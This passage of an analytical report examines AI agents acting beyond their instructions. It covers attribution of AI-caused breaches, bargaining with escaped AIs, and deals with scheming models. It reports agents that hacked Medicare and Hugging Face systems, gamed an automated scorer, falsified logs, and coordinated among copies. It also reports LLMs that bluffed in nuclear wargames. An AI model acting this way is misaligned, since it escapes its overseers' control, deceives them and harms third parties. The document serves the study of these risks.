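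Even a true admission was easy to miss, because OpenAI sent it to a public inbox that staff checked once a day and that tended to attract hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. The agency's experts then needed several days to confirm the flaw, and they could not learn from this whether anyone at OpenAI had wanted the agent to exploit it. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend", and the Australians had to take much of this on trust. That was probably not difficult, because an American company had little to gain from hacking a friendly government for health statistics and file names.

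An attack in the strait would be easier to attribute in some ways. The rival would notice dead radar stations immediately, and the home state would be watching its own fleet instead of searching through billions of old test runs. But the two governments would have much less time and no friendly relationship to rely on.

### The same breach between rivals

Zilan Qian told Channel 4 News that if an American AI agent hacked a Chinese website, or the reverse, each side would need a way to convince the other that its agents had acted on their own. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing called the prospect "really terrifying". She said the danger is greater when two countries trust each other less, because people would not know whether a model had gone wrong or someone had acted deliberately.

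A crisis could also begin without anybody intending an attack. In The Straits Times, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai describes how one country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Jiang wants a military hotline so that a government can say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. In the first hour, a government may not know enough to say more than that it is investigating. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that such a line would work quickly. She writes that Chinese officials do not want to communicate with the United States until their top leaders have decided on a response, which may take days.

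NonZero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*, a newsletter article from July 2026, describes how a government could blame the wrong party for an attack. In its scenario, a group with no ties to any government uses an AI agent to shut down part of the American power grid. Commentators hostile to China blame Beijing on circumstantial evidence, the president retaliates against Chinese power grids, and the two countries escalate. The article points out that the company Hugging Face did not know who had broken into its systems that July until OpenAI admitted that its models had done it.

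Shashank Joshi, a journalist at *The Economist*, replied that the United States was unlikely to wrongly blame China for an attack like this. Even if it did, he added, the evidence suggests that retaliation for cyberattacks is usually limited. An unnamed person, described in the article as well known in AI policy, said the government would not jump to a conclusion if it could not tell China from a rogue AI. According to the article, both replies assume a president who appoints honest intelligence officials and listens to them.

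Participants in RAND's exercise wanted better attribution before committing themselves, which supports the more relaxed view. But there was also evidence for the opposing view, because fear of another attack made participants more willing to act aggressively without that attribution.

Companies are already making the kind of denial that a government would have to judge. In October 2026, a group of researchers with roots in California reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map app. According to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), Tencent's AI division accepted that some agents had shown "unintended web-browsing behavior", but said it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination. This may well be true, but a company that had directed the agents would probably have said much the same.

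### How much a denial is worth

An example with illustrative figures shows how much the rival in the strait should learn from a denial. The rival initially assigns a probability of 0.3 to the AI having acted alone and 0.7 to the home state having ordered the attack. The home state then denies giving the order. If it is innocent, the probability that it issues this denial is 0.9, since it may be too confused to respond. If it is guilty, the probability is 0.6, since lying is easy but some governments would rather say nothing.

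Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a belief in the light of new evidence. The probability that the home state is innocent and denies the attack is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The probability that it is guilty and denies the attack is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Once the rival has heard the denial, its belief that the AI acted alone should be

0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42) = 0.39.

The denial has raised the rival's belief by only nine percentage points, because a guilty state would often say the same thing.

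Now suppose the home state supports its denial with evidence. An innocent state could do this nine times in ten, but a guilty one only one time in ten. The second product falls to 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and the rival's belief rises to

0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) = 0.79.

Whether this is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that protecting its own systems without blaming anyone is worth 0 to the rival. Joining forces with the home state is worth 4 if the AI acted alone, but −6 if the home state is the attacker. Retaliating against the home state is worth 2 if it is the attacker and −10 if the AI acted alone. The rival should then join forces if it thinks the probability that the AI acted alone is above 0.6, retaliate if it thinks the probability is below about 0.17, and otherwise protect its own systems.

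| What the rival hears | Belief that the AI acted alone | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 | Protect itself |
| A bare denial | 0.39 | Protect itself |
| A denial with evidence | 0.79 | Join forces |
| No denial when it expected one | 0.10 | Retaliate |

The last row may be the most worrying. An innocent state fails to deny the attack one time in ten and a guilty state four times in ten, so silence looks like guilt. But officials can be slow, as Freeman points out. If an innocent government would respond within a day 20% of the time and a guilty one 15% of the time, a day's silence should lower the rival's belief that the government is innocent only from 0.30 to 0.29. A rival that does not know how slowly the other government works could mistake a delay for guilt and start a war.

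The result also depends on how suspicious the rival was initially. If its starting belief is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the same evidence raises it only to 0.5, which is too low for cooperation. This fits Xiao Qian's worry about countries that trust each other less, since evidence that persuades a wary neighbour may not persuade a hostile one.

Genuine escapes make the excuse more believable. Suppose several AI systems have already broken free, and the rival now starts with a 0.55 belief that the excuse is true. A bare denial raises that to 0.65, so the rival joins forces with the home state, even though a guilty state would have sent the same denial 60% of the time. Guilty states would notice this and deny more often. If they denied as often as innocent states, the rival would learn nothing from a denial.

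The example has only two suspects, but RAND's participants also considered terrorists, and someone else might have hijacked the AI. So evidence that the home state gave no order would not prove that the AI acted for itself.

### Evidence that a guilty state would struggle to produce

RAND's participants wanted to be able to trace an AI agent to its origin or owner, and to work out whether an attack was accidental or intentional. The two problems need different evidence. Boats in the home state's colours are easy to trace, but their origin is weak evidence of who gave the order.

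The most convincing evidence would probably be an act that a guilty state could fake only by giving up something valuable. If the home state sinks its own boats and cuts power to its own data centres in view of the rival, it is giving up weapons it would want to keep if they still obeyed it. A guilty state might sacrifice a few old boats to look innocent, so the rival should consider how valuable the losses are as well as how many there are. The rival would also need satellites or aircraft to see the losses, since its radars are down.

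The home state could hand over the AI's records, including its instructions and what it did with them. In the Medicare case, the records of an ordinary research task would support OpenAI's account. But a state that had ordered an attack could write false records, and so could the AI. VOA notes that the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs. The home state could make tampering harder by giving a neutral country a digital fingerprint of each day's records, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A match would show that nobody had rewritten the records since that day, but they could still be incomplete, for example if an admiral had given the order by telephone.

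A copy of the AI would let the rival run its own tests. If the copy attacked radar stations in simulations without being told to, the home state's story would be more believable. Participants in RAND's exercise wanted to capture and analyse versions of the AI for similar reasons, though they doubted the US government had enough expertise to do it quickly without the companies that build such systems. The home state could cheat by handing over a different model, or one it had trained to misbehave.

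Practical help may be easier to check than any of this. The home state could tell the rival which security flaw the AI had used and where its servers were. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described the flaw, and the agency confirmed it. A guilty state could reveal one flaw and keep others in reserve, but it would give up the one it had just used.

Several kinds of evidence are more convincing than one only if the same trick could not have produced them all. In the example, a second, independent piece of evidence as strong as the first would raise the rival's belief from 0.79 to 0.97. If both pieces came from a server that the AI controlled, the second might add nothing.

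### Why a state might withhold the evidence

An innocent home state may still have good reasons to withhold its evidence. The AI's records could reveal how the state's fleet fights, and a copy of the AI would give the rival a weapon. The home state's own spies may have been using the flaw that the AI exploited. Paul Triolo told VOA that whether the US-China incident channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

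The evidence may also belong to a company with its own interests. RAND's participants recognised that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information about the AI's behaviour. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in the Khaleej Times article that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". Legal risk gives companies another reason to stay silent. After OpenAI's admission, the Australian government responded by asking whether anyone had committed a crime.

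Victims also have reasons to keep details secret. Information Age reports that the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publicise the Medicare breach without mutual consent. In the strait, the rival might refuse to say how it traced the attack, because the answer would show what its intelligence services can see. It might not even admit how many of its radars had failed. The home state would then be trying to disprove an accusation without knowing the evidence for it.

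Secrecy of this kind makes refusals less informative. Suppose that only 40% of innocent states would hand over their evidence, instead of 90%, and that guilty states still manage to produce some evidence 10% of the time. If the home state refuses, the rival's belief that it is innocent falls from 0.30 to 0.22, instead of to 0.05 as it would at the 90% rate. The rival then protects itself instead of retaliating, so common secrecy protects states that refuse, whether they are innocent or guilty.

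The states could ask a neutral laboratory to examine the evidence and report only whether it supported the home state's account. They would need to choose the laboratory before a crisis, and neither could be sure that the other had not infiltrated it. The rival may also not want an answer if it has been waiting for an excuse to seize the strait. It has that excuse as long as it can claim that the home state attacked first, and it can reject any evidence as incomplete.

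## Whose promises can be believed

Good evidence might show who attacked the radar stations, but not what anyone will do next year. Before recruiting the AI, the rival has to believe that the AI won't turn on it. Before returning the boats, the AI has to believe that the home state won't delete it afterward. Neither state can safely refuse the AI's offers unless it believes that the other will too.

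### Why rational parties break bargains

A commitment problem exists when a bargain fails because one party will later have reason to break it and the others know this. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) treats it as one of two main reasons why rational states fight when they could divide what they are fighting over and avoid the damage. The other is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. Better intelligence can reduce the information problem, but two states that know everything about each other can still have a commitment problem, because no authority above them will punish the one that cheats.

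Fearon describes several ways this can happen, and all of them are present in the strait. One is a large advantage to striking first. Suppose two equally strong parties are dividing something worth 1, and fighting costs each of them 0.1. If a surprise attack raises a party's chance of winning to 65%, each expects 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 from attacking first. They can't both get 0.55, so whatever division they agree on, at least one will be tempted to attack. Another is a coming shift in power, like the one that led the states to attack a growing AI in an earlier example.

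A bargain can also fail because the thing on offer, such as a server hall, would make the AI stronger. The AI could promise to ask for only one hall, but it would have less reason to keep that promise once it had the hall.

Fearon also considered indivisible stakes, but thought them a less convincing explanation for war. Powell (2006) argues that these are commitment problems too. Two states that both want a whole island could toss a coin for it, provided the loser would accept the result.

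### The AI's promise to a patron

Whether the rival can trust an AI that has already left the home state depends on why it left. If the home state was about to delete it, the rival removes that motive by leaving it running. If it left because it wanted more computing power than the home state would give it, the rival can expect it to leave again as soon as somebody offers more. Salib and Goldstein (2026) mention a similar case in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, in which an AI might copy itself to its owner's competitor in return for resources or a little freedom.

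The AI could also make a promise sincerely and still break it. The copy that made the promise may not be the one running the drones a year later, and the rival has no reliable way to inspect either copy's goals.

A patron is safest while the AI needs something that only the patron can supply. Suppose the rival's electricity is worth 1 a month to the AI, and the AI gives each month 95% of the weight of the month before. Staying loyal is then worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. If the AI turns on the rival, it gets 40 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so it stays loyal as long as its chance of success is below 50%. The rival may be raising that chance with every server hall it provides. And if the home state can offer equally good electricity worth 1.5 a month, which comes to 30 in all, the AI can simply leave. (These figures are illustrative.)

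Promises would also be easier to believe if the AI and the rival exchanged help for resources in small stages. If the rival provides a year's resources in advance, the AI has no further reason to help, and if the rival waits until the end of the year, it has no further reason to provide them. With many small exchanges, neither can lose much at a time. They should leave the end date open, because a known last exchange would invite cheating, as a known final round does in a truel. Electricity is safer for the rival to provide than chips, because the AI uses it up but could keep chips and use them against the rival.

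A deal carried out in stages works for services that can be delivered in small pieces, such as reports on the home state's radar, but not for the one the rival may want most, a single attack that wins the strait.

The patron could also insist that the AI stay exposed to punishment, for instance by running all its important copies in one building where the rival controls the power. This works only if the AI has no good copies elsewhere, which would be very hard to prove. It also makes the AI more dependent on the rival's promise not to switch it off.

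### A state's promise to the AI

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, whose work on war between people and AI was discussed earlier, model this worry as a prisoner's dilemma. People attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, and the AI attacks by permanently disempowering people. Each cell lists the AI's payoff first, then people's.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
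|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A contract not to attack wouldn't change this, because a successful attack would leave nobody to sue and no court to enforce the contract.

Salib and Goldstein also doubt that giving AI systems a right not to be deleted would be enough. In their example, people respect that right but make the AI work mostly for them. People get 3,500 and the AI gets 1,500, so it obeys, because attacking would bring it only 1,000. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, this arrangement is impossible. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, which leaves people with less than 2,999, and they can get 3,000 by leaving it alone. People also give something up for as long as they respect the right, so an AI has reason to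 expect them to withdraw it.

One proposal would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then trade a vaccine design for computing power, and a court could enforce the deal because it is small. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained from a one-sided attack. Both sides therefore keep trading, as long as the series of deals has no known end.

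This result depends heavily on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that adding it would generally just require more deals. But if each side values the next deal at *δ* times the present one, an endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which reaches 5,000 only if *δ* is at least 0.9994. With one deal a day, a deal a year from now would have to be worth about 80% as much as a deal today, which seems possible. With one deal a month, the figure would be more than 99%. If *δ* were lower than 0.9994, no number of extra deals would be enough, though deals that grew more valuable over time could be.

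The evidence that trade promotes peace is encouraging, but it comes from studies of people. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite research that found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other. Each side in the model can hope to remove the other permanently, but neither side could in either of these cases.

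Trade also has to stay worthwhile. Salib and Goldstein think people could keep selling their labour even to AI systems that were better at every task, because an AI gains by spending its time on its most valuable work and paying people to do the rest. They accept that rights would stop protecting people if people had nothing left to offer.

In the strait, the party making the promise would be a government. A court can make a company pay what it owes an AI, but the home state's courts are unlikely to stop their own navy from destroying an AI that stole its boats. The government could also change the law. Contract rights create another problem when there are two states, because an AI free to sell its services might sell them to the enemy. Allowing such sales would make it legal for the enemy to recruit the AI, while forbidding them would leave the AI with fewer buyers and less reason to stay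 within the law.

### Deals before an escape

A state might do better to make its offer early. *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), from the American AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes deals with AI systems that secretly work against their developers but have less than a 1% chance of gaining lasting control. Such an AI can't expect to win, and a more capable successor will soon replace it. In return for payment, it would reveal its real goals, stop sabotaging safety research and report any security flaws it knew about.

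The payment would go to a foundation whose trustees had a duty to serve the AI's interests. A third party would hold most of the money in escrow until the terms were met. Years later, people with better tools for examining AI systems would decide whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI would have a reason to behave in the meantime, since it would receive that money only if people were still in charge.

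The proposal also describes a three-way contest, in which an early AI can side with people or with a later, stronger AI that might reward it for its help. Redwood Research thinks people have a big advantage because they already exist and can negotiate openly, while the later AI can't yet promise anything.

The AI would have good reasons to doubt an offer of amnesty. Developers already teach AI systems false facts in experiments, so the offer might be another test. If the home state had ever tested its military AI with a fake amnesty, a real one would be harder to believe. Negotiating is also risky for the AI, because people can keep a record of what it reveals, while by default it forgets the conversation.

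Long delays make this worse. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* builds on the Redwood proposal and on Lukas Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*. It suggests favouring deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon over deals that rest on long-term human promises. In the strait, the AI could return one boat for each week of electricity, but this wouldn't protect it after it returned the last boat, because it would have nothing left to trade.

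The AI in the strait is no longer an early case either. It has boats, and copies abroad that the home state cannot retrain or study, so it would probably want much more than an AI still under its developers' control. Paying it might also encourage other AI systems to escape, but a rule against paying would leave it no reason to return anything. Offering better terms to AI systems that come forward before they escape would at least give them a reason to do so.

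### The states' promises to each other

To unite against the AI, the two states need a promise about what happens afterwards, because if they capture it together, whichever of them controls it could use it against the other. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems like this one create a significant risk of war before any state has built a superintelligence.

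In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. In their model, State A is about to gain a decisive advantage, and State B fears it. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only State A knows which.

State A first chooses a penalty, *m*, that it will suffer if it ever exploits its advantage. State B then decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each state would lose *c*. If State B does not start a war, State A gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it. If it does, State B loses *V*<sub>B</sub>, which is more than *c*. An aggressive State A then gets *V*<sub>D</sub> − *m*, while a restrained one gets −*m*, because it gains nothing from exploiting the advantage but still suffers the penalty. If State A does not exploit the advantage, both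 states get 0.

The main result is that a penalty can make either type of State A show restraint only if

*m* ≥ *V*<sub>D</sub>.

Suppose exploiting the advantage is worth 50 to an aggressive state. A penalty of 30 would still leave it with a gain of 20, so it would promise restraint, wait for its advantage and then attack. A penalty of 50 removes the gain. State B still doesn't know which type it faces, because both types accept the penalty, but it no longer needs to know because neither type would gain by attacking.

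Patell and Guest find that sacrifices made in advance don't make a state's promises believable. If State A scraps 30 worth of warships to show good faith, the ships are gone whatever it does next, and an aggressive state still has 50 to gain. An aggressive state would even give up more than a restrained one to avoid a preventive war, because it has more to gain later.

State A's intentions may also change, for example after an election. If a restrained State A has a probability *p* of becoming aggressive, State B holds back only if *p* is at most *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>. If war lowers its payoff by 20 and defeat lowers it by 100, State B will accept a risk of up to 20%.

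The same threshold shows why uncertainty makes reassurance easier. Suppose, for illustration, that State B thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that State A will get it if it is, and an 80% chance that State A would then exploit it. The overall risk is 24%, so State B attacks. If modest measures reduce the 80% to 60%, the overall risk falls to 18% and State B holds back. Patell and Guest similarly think restraint is very hard to prove to an adversary that is certain of the danger, but more feasible if the adversary has realistic doubts.

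A large enough penalty for breaking a promise is hard to find. Making the promise public may not help much, because voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy, and other governments would have less influence over a state with overwhelming power. One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas is for the state to keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could destroy the chips if the state broke its promise. The state might try to seize them first, but it would then have to attack two places at once.

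They also discuss weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack, and systems that automatically disable a state's own assets if it strikes first. Both depend on sensors that nobody can fool. Such sensors would be hard to build even for a contest between two states, and an AI with cyber tools could make the task much harder. By faking evidence that one state had struck first, the AI might disarm that state without firing a shot.

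The model also assumes that State A controls its own AI. A state that has recruited the AI in the strait may not control it, so the state could accept a huge penalty for breaking its word and still be unable to promise credibly that the AI would show restraint.

### How long both states can refuse the AI

The states could also rely on the threat of retaliation. In the recruitment game, with a 10% chance that the AI betrays its patron, each state gets 3 a round if both refuse the AI, 2 if both bid for it, and 4 if it recruits the AI alone. Both states bid if they play only one round, but they may behave differently if they expect to face the same choice again.

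Suppose each state refuses as long as the other does, and bids in every later round once the other has bid. The retaliation is credible, because bidding is the better reply to a state that bids. Let *δ* be the weight a state gives the next round compared with this one. It is lower if the state is impatient or thinks the contest may soon end. Refusing forever is worth 3/(1 − *δ*). Bidding now brings 4 once and 2 in every later round, so mutual refusal lasts if

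3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 4 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*),

which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1/2.

The AI can make this harder by improving its offer. If it adds weapon designs that raise the payoff to recruiting it alone from 4 to 6, the states have to give the next round a weight of at least 3/4. Secrecy helps the AI too, because a state that hides the deal enjoys its advantage for longer before the other retaliates. (The payoffs are illustrative.)

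| Payoff to recruiting the AI alone | Weight needed if the other state finds out after one round | Weight needed if it finds out after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

The AI's best offer may be one that ends the contest. If it can help the rival defeat the home state completely, there will be no later rounds in which the home state can retaliate. The rival will then keep refusing only if the total future value of refusal, 3/(1 − *δ*), is at least as large as the prize. When *δ* is 3/4, refusal is worth 12, so the rival will accept any prize above 12. For the rival to refuse a prize of 30, *δ* would have to be at least 0.9. If victory would bring the winner 6 in every round from then on, it is worth twice as much as refusal however patient the states are.

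An AI looking for a patron therefore has reason to offer one state a quick and final victory instead of steady help. It also does better to approach a state that already expects the contest to end soon, perhaps because war seems close or because the AI is growing fast.

But a patron also has most reason to doubt an offer of final victory. The rival can't trade for it in small stages, and victory would remove the common enemy that held the rival and the AI together. Suppose the prize is worth 30, but the rival thinks there is a 60% chance that the AI will turn on it afterwards and leave it with nothing. The offer is then worth only 12, and mutual refusal can last with a weight of 3/4 after all.

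The home state could therefore protect itself by showing the rival how the AI broke its earlier promises. The rival might suspect the home state of exaggerating, since it would say much the same about a loyal AI that it wanted back.

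## How AI systems have behaved so far

The rival could judge an AI's promises better if it knew how such systems treat enemies, partners and copies of themselves. There are no reports of an AI choosing between two governments, so the evidence is indirect. Some comes from role-play, where researchers ask a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to act as a leader in a crisis, and nothing happens to the model if it loses. Some comes from training, where success or failure changes how a system behaves afterwards. The rest comes from things AI systems did that nobody had planned.

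### Bluffing in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

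GPT-5.2 and Claude did what they had announced nearly three-quarters of the time, and Gemini about half the time. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but it went further than it had announced 70% of the time at middle levels and 60% of the time at high levels. Its opponents had a record of its earlier turns but did not adapt. Payne thinks Claude was deliberately building trust that it could later exploit.

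If a military AI behaved this way, trading with it in small stages would be less safe than the previous section suggested, because it might keep fifty small promises and then break a large one.

The games are weaker evidence about how a model would treat an ally, because each model had an enemy and no partner. According to one of the paper's appendices, each side saw the other's announcement and action together, only after the turn ended. If so, a false announcement could affect a model's reputation but could not mislead the other side during that turn.

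Payne also included accidents, in which the simulation replaced a model's action with a more drastic one and disclosed the change only to that model. This happened at least once in 86% of the games. The models sometimes treated the accidents as useful. Claude reasoned that an accident might provide cover for deliberate nuclear threats, and Gemini reasoned that one had made it look reckless in a way that helped it. The earlier discussion of attribution assumed that an innocent state wants its rival to believe it is innocent. These examples suggest that a state might instead prefer to take credit for an attack it never ordered.

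### Threats and deadlines

Nuclear threats rarely made the other side back down. After 268 nuclear-level actions, ranging from alerts to the use of weapons, opponents reduced their level of violence only 25% of the time. The figure was 18% after a model had used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The threats that worked came mostly from models that had already shown they would follow through. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing badly.

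These results look discouraging for mutual deterrence, but the design of the games explains part of them. Each game began in a crisis with one side already cast as the aggressor, so the games could not show whether a threat would have prevented the crisis. The rules also gave territory to whichever side escalated further, which made concessions a poor way to win. Some older evidence suggests that the models themselves are also part of the reason. In a 2024 study of a US-China wargame that Payne cites, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

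Deadlines made a large difference. The scenario set a deadline in twelve of the games, and the models knew of no deadline in nine. The table leaves out games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that its opponents learned they could safely escalate against it, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with one. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign just before time ran out, and an accident turned the campaign into all-out war. Gemini had noted that GPT-5.2 tended to do less than it threatened, and expected a conventional attack. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had planned to exploit its reputation or changed its behaviour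 as defeat approached.

This resembles the truels with a known final round, where a player shoots once it no longer has to fear retaliation. GPT-5.2 also had a more immediate reason to act, because it was about to lose. An AI that expects its home state to delete it next week may be in a similar position, even if it has been restrained until then. A patron that tests a copy of an AI in simulated wars should therefore include some wars that the copy is about to lose permanently.

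These results come from only 21 games, so they are suggestive at best. Each deadline was also part of a scenario, so Payne could not fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's. Companies have since replaced all three models with newer ones, which may behave differently.

Copies of the same model still treated each other as opponents. Two copies of Claude, which each believed the other's threats, reached the nuclear level by the fourth turn and finished their game in seven. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. If two states lost control of similar AI systems, the similarity alone would not make those systems allies.

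### Cooperation in two-player games

The models in *GT-HarmBench* had more chance to cooperate. The collection contains 1,535 short scenarios, each built on one of six two-player games, and each of 15 models played them against a copy of itself. The models reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas and 57% of the stag hunts. The small gap is surprising because a player in a stag hunt has no reason to cheat a partner that cooperates.

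The averages hide large differences between models. The table gives the share of best joint outcomes for six of them.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |

Gemini 3 Flash comes closest to what game theory would predict, since it usually defects in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates in the stag hunt. GPT-5.2 does the reverse. It may defect in the stag hunt to avoid cooperating alone, which is the worst result in that game. But cooperating alone is also the worst result in the prisoner's dilemma, where it usually cooperates, so caution cannot be the whole explanation. A government that had watched an AI play one of these games would have little idea how it would behave in the other.

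The same model may also behave differently when the description of a game changes. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the share of best joint outcomes by an average of 10.6 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a game in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. When the researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models chose the selfish option in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. So a state that sends an AI a bare list of payoffs might get a more selfish reply than one that explains what is at stake for everyone.

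Promises sometimes made outcomes worse. The researchers gave six models aids to cooperation, including messages before the game and binding contracts. In Chicken, a model that learned the other would swerve often drove straight on. Because both models did this, crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. The earlier game, in which each state hoped the other would attack the AI, is a version of Chicken where waiting replaces driving straight on. A state that promises to attack the AI may therefore encourage the other to wait. If both states promise to attack, both may wait, and the AI may survive.

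A trusted mediator that privately recommended a move to each player helped most, raising the share of best joint outcomes across all six games from 62% to about 93%. But this mediator had no interests of its own, whereas an AI that offered to mediate between the two states in the strait would have some. The result shows that models often follow good advice from a third party, but it doesn't show whether they would notice bad advice.

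These were single games, and a model might behave differently if it expected to meet the same opponent again. Payne describes an earlier tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's model exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that defected, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when opponents took advantage of them. The models also reasoned about how long a game would probably last. This is some evidence that the prospect of future dealings can influence an AI, though the influence was much stronger on some models than on others.

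Two rival states would probably have different AI systems, so games between different models may be a better guide to how those systems would behave than games between copies of one model. In *GT-HarmBench*, different models reached the best joint outcome six percentage points less often on average than copies did, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

Role-play is also poor evidence if a model detects that it is being tested and changes its behavior. The researchers had another AI look for signs of this in the written reasoning of ten models, and it found them in only 0.34% of the sample. That is reassuring, but a model could treat a scenario as a test without writing that down.

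### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents carried out a large joint operation that nobody had asked for. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a target program and bring back a piece of data as proof. Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be exploited.

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI systems. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they shared a service that supplied software, and some discovered they could use it to leave notes for one another. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task started what became the main message board. Three hours after the board's first message, 53 agents had posted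 more than 1,100. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running without its usual safeguards against hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

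The hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were trying to cheat on the test. They had already worked out how to produce the required proof without breaking into the test's targets, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and not to steal answers. OpenAI's scorer did not check their records.

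The agents formed a coalition and divided the work. One agent with a large remaining budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board. While active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments there, and the recipients often passed work on to others. The agents agreed on ways to claim a task, pause work or veto a plan, but they still sometimes came into conflict. Of 533 agents already using the board, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. METR reports that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one agent refused because it considered the attack malicious.

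Some agents even risked their own tasks to help the others. A few tried to take down their own target programs to see whether easier versions would load in their place. If the experiment failed, the agent would almost certainly fail its task. Other agents tried to recruit volunteers by pressuring those with little budget left. Many volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances of passing, so they may have been less selfless than they seem. But they could have stopped working, and instead they ran experiments whose results would mostly benefit others.

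The agents had little to bargain over, unlike the parties in the strait. A method of cheating that worked for one agent would probably work for many, and an agent could share it without losing it. Excluding an agent would have gained the others nothing, whereas in the earlier three-way division of a prize, any two parties could gain by excluding the third. The attack is therefore good evidence that copies of an AI can organise themselves quickly when they want the same thing, but weak evidence about how they would behave if they had to divide something scarce.

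The copies that fought each other in Payne's games had opposing roles, while the agents in July had similar tasks and a common problem. Compatible goals seem to matter at least as much as being built alike. In the strait, the AI's copies may work together as long as they all want to stay switched on. If the rival offered one copy a secure server hall and the home state offered another an amnesty, their interests might diverge. The states could then try a wedge strategy of their own against the copies.

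The agents were willing to deceive, but METR found that they altered records to fool the automated scorer, not people. About 7% of the records it examined contained faked results, all of them small and obvious tests. METR might have missed more skilful fakes.

The agents also did not switch sides in this report's sense. They were not choosing between rival patrons, and none of the projects that METR describes involved approaching a government. Like the agent in the Medicare breach, they were trying to get around an obstacle to an assigned task. OpenAI describes their actions as an unintended "byproduct" of trying to solve the tests. An AI that attacks a company to pass a test may be dangerous, but it is not necessarily looking for allies or power.

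The investigation had limits too. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. They had too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that the model had lied but could not rule it out. The investigators also did not examine whether the agents would have caused more harm in other circumstances, which is what a government facing an armed AI would most want to know.

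### What the agents may have learned in training

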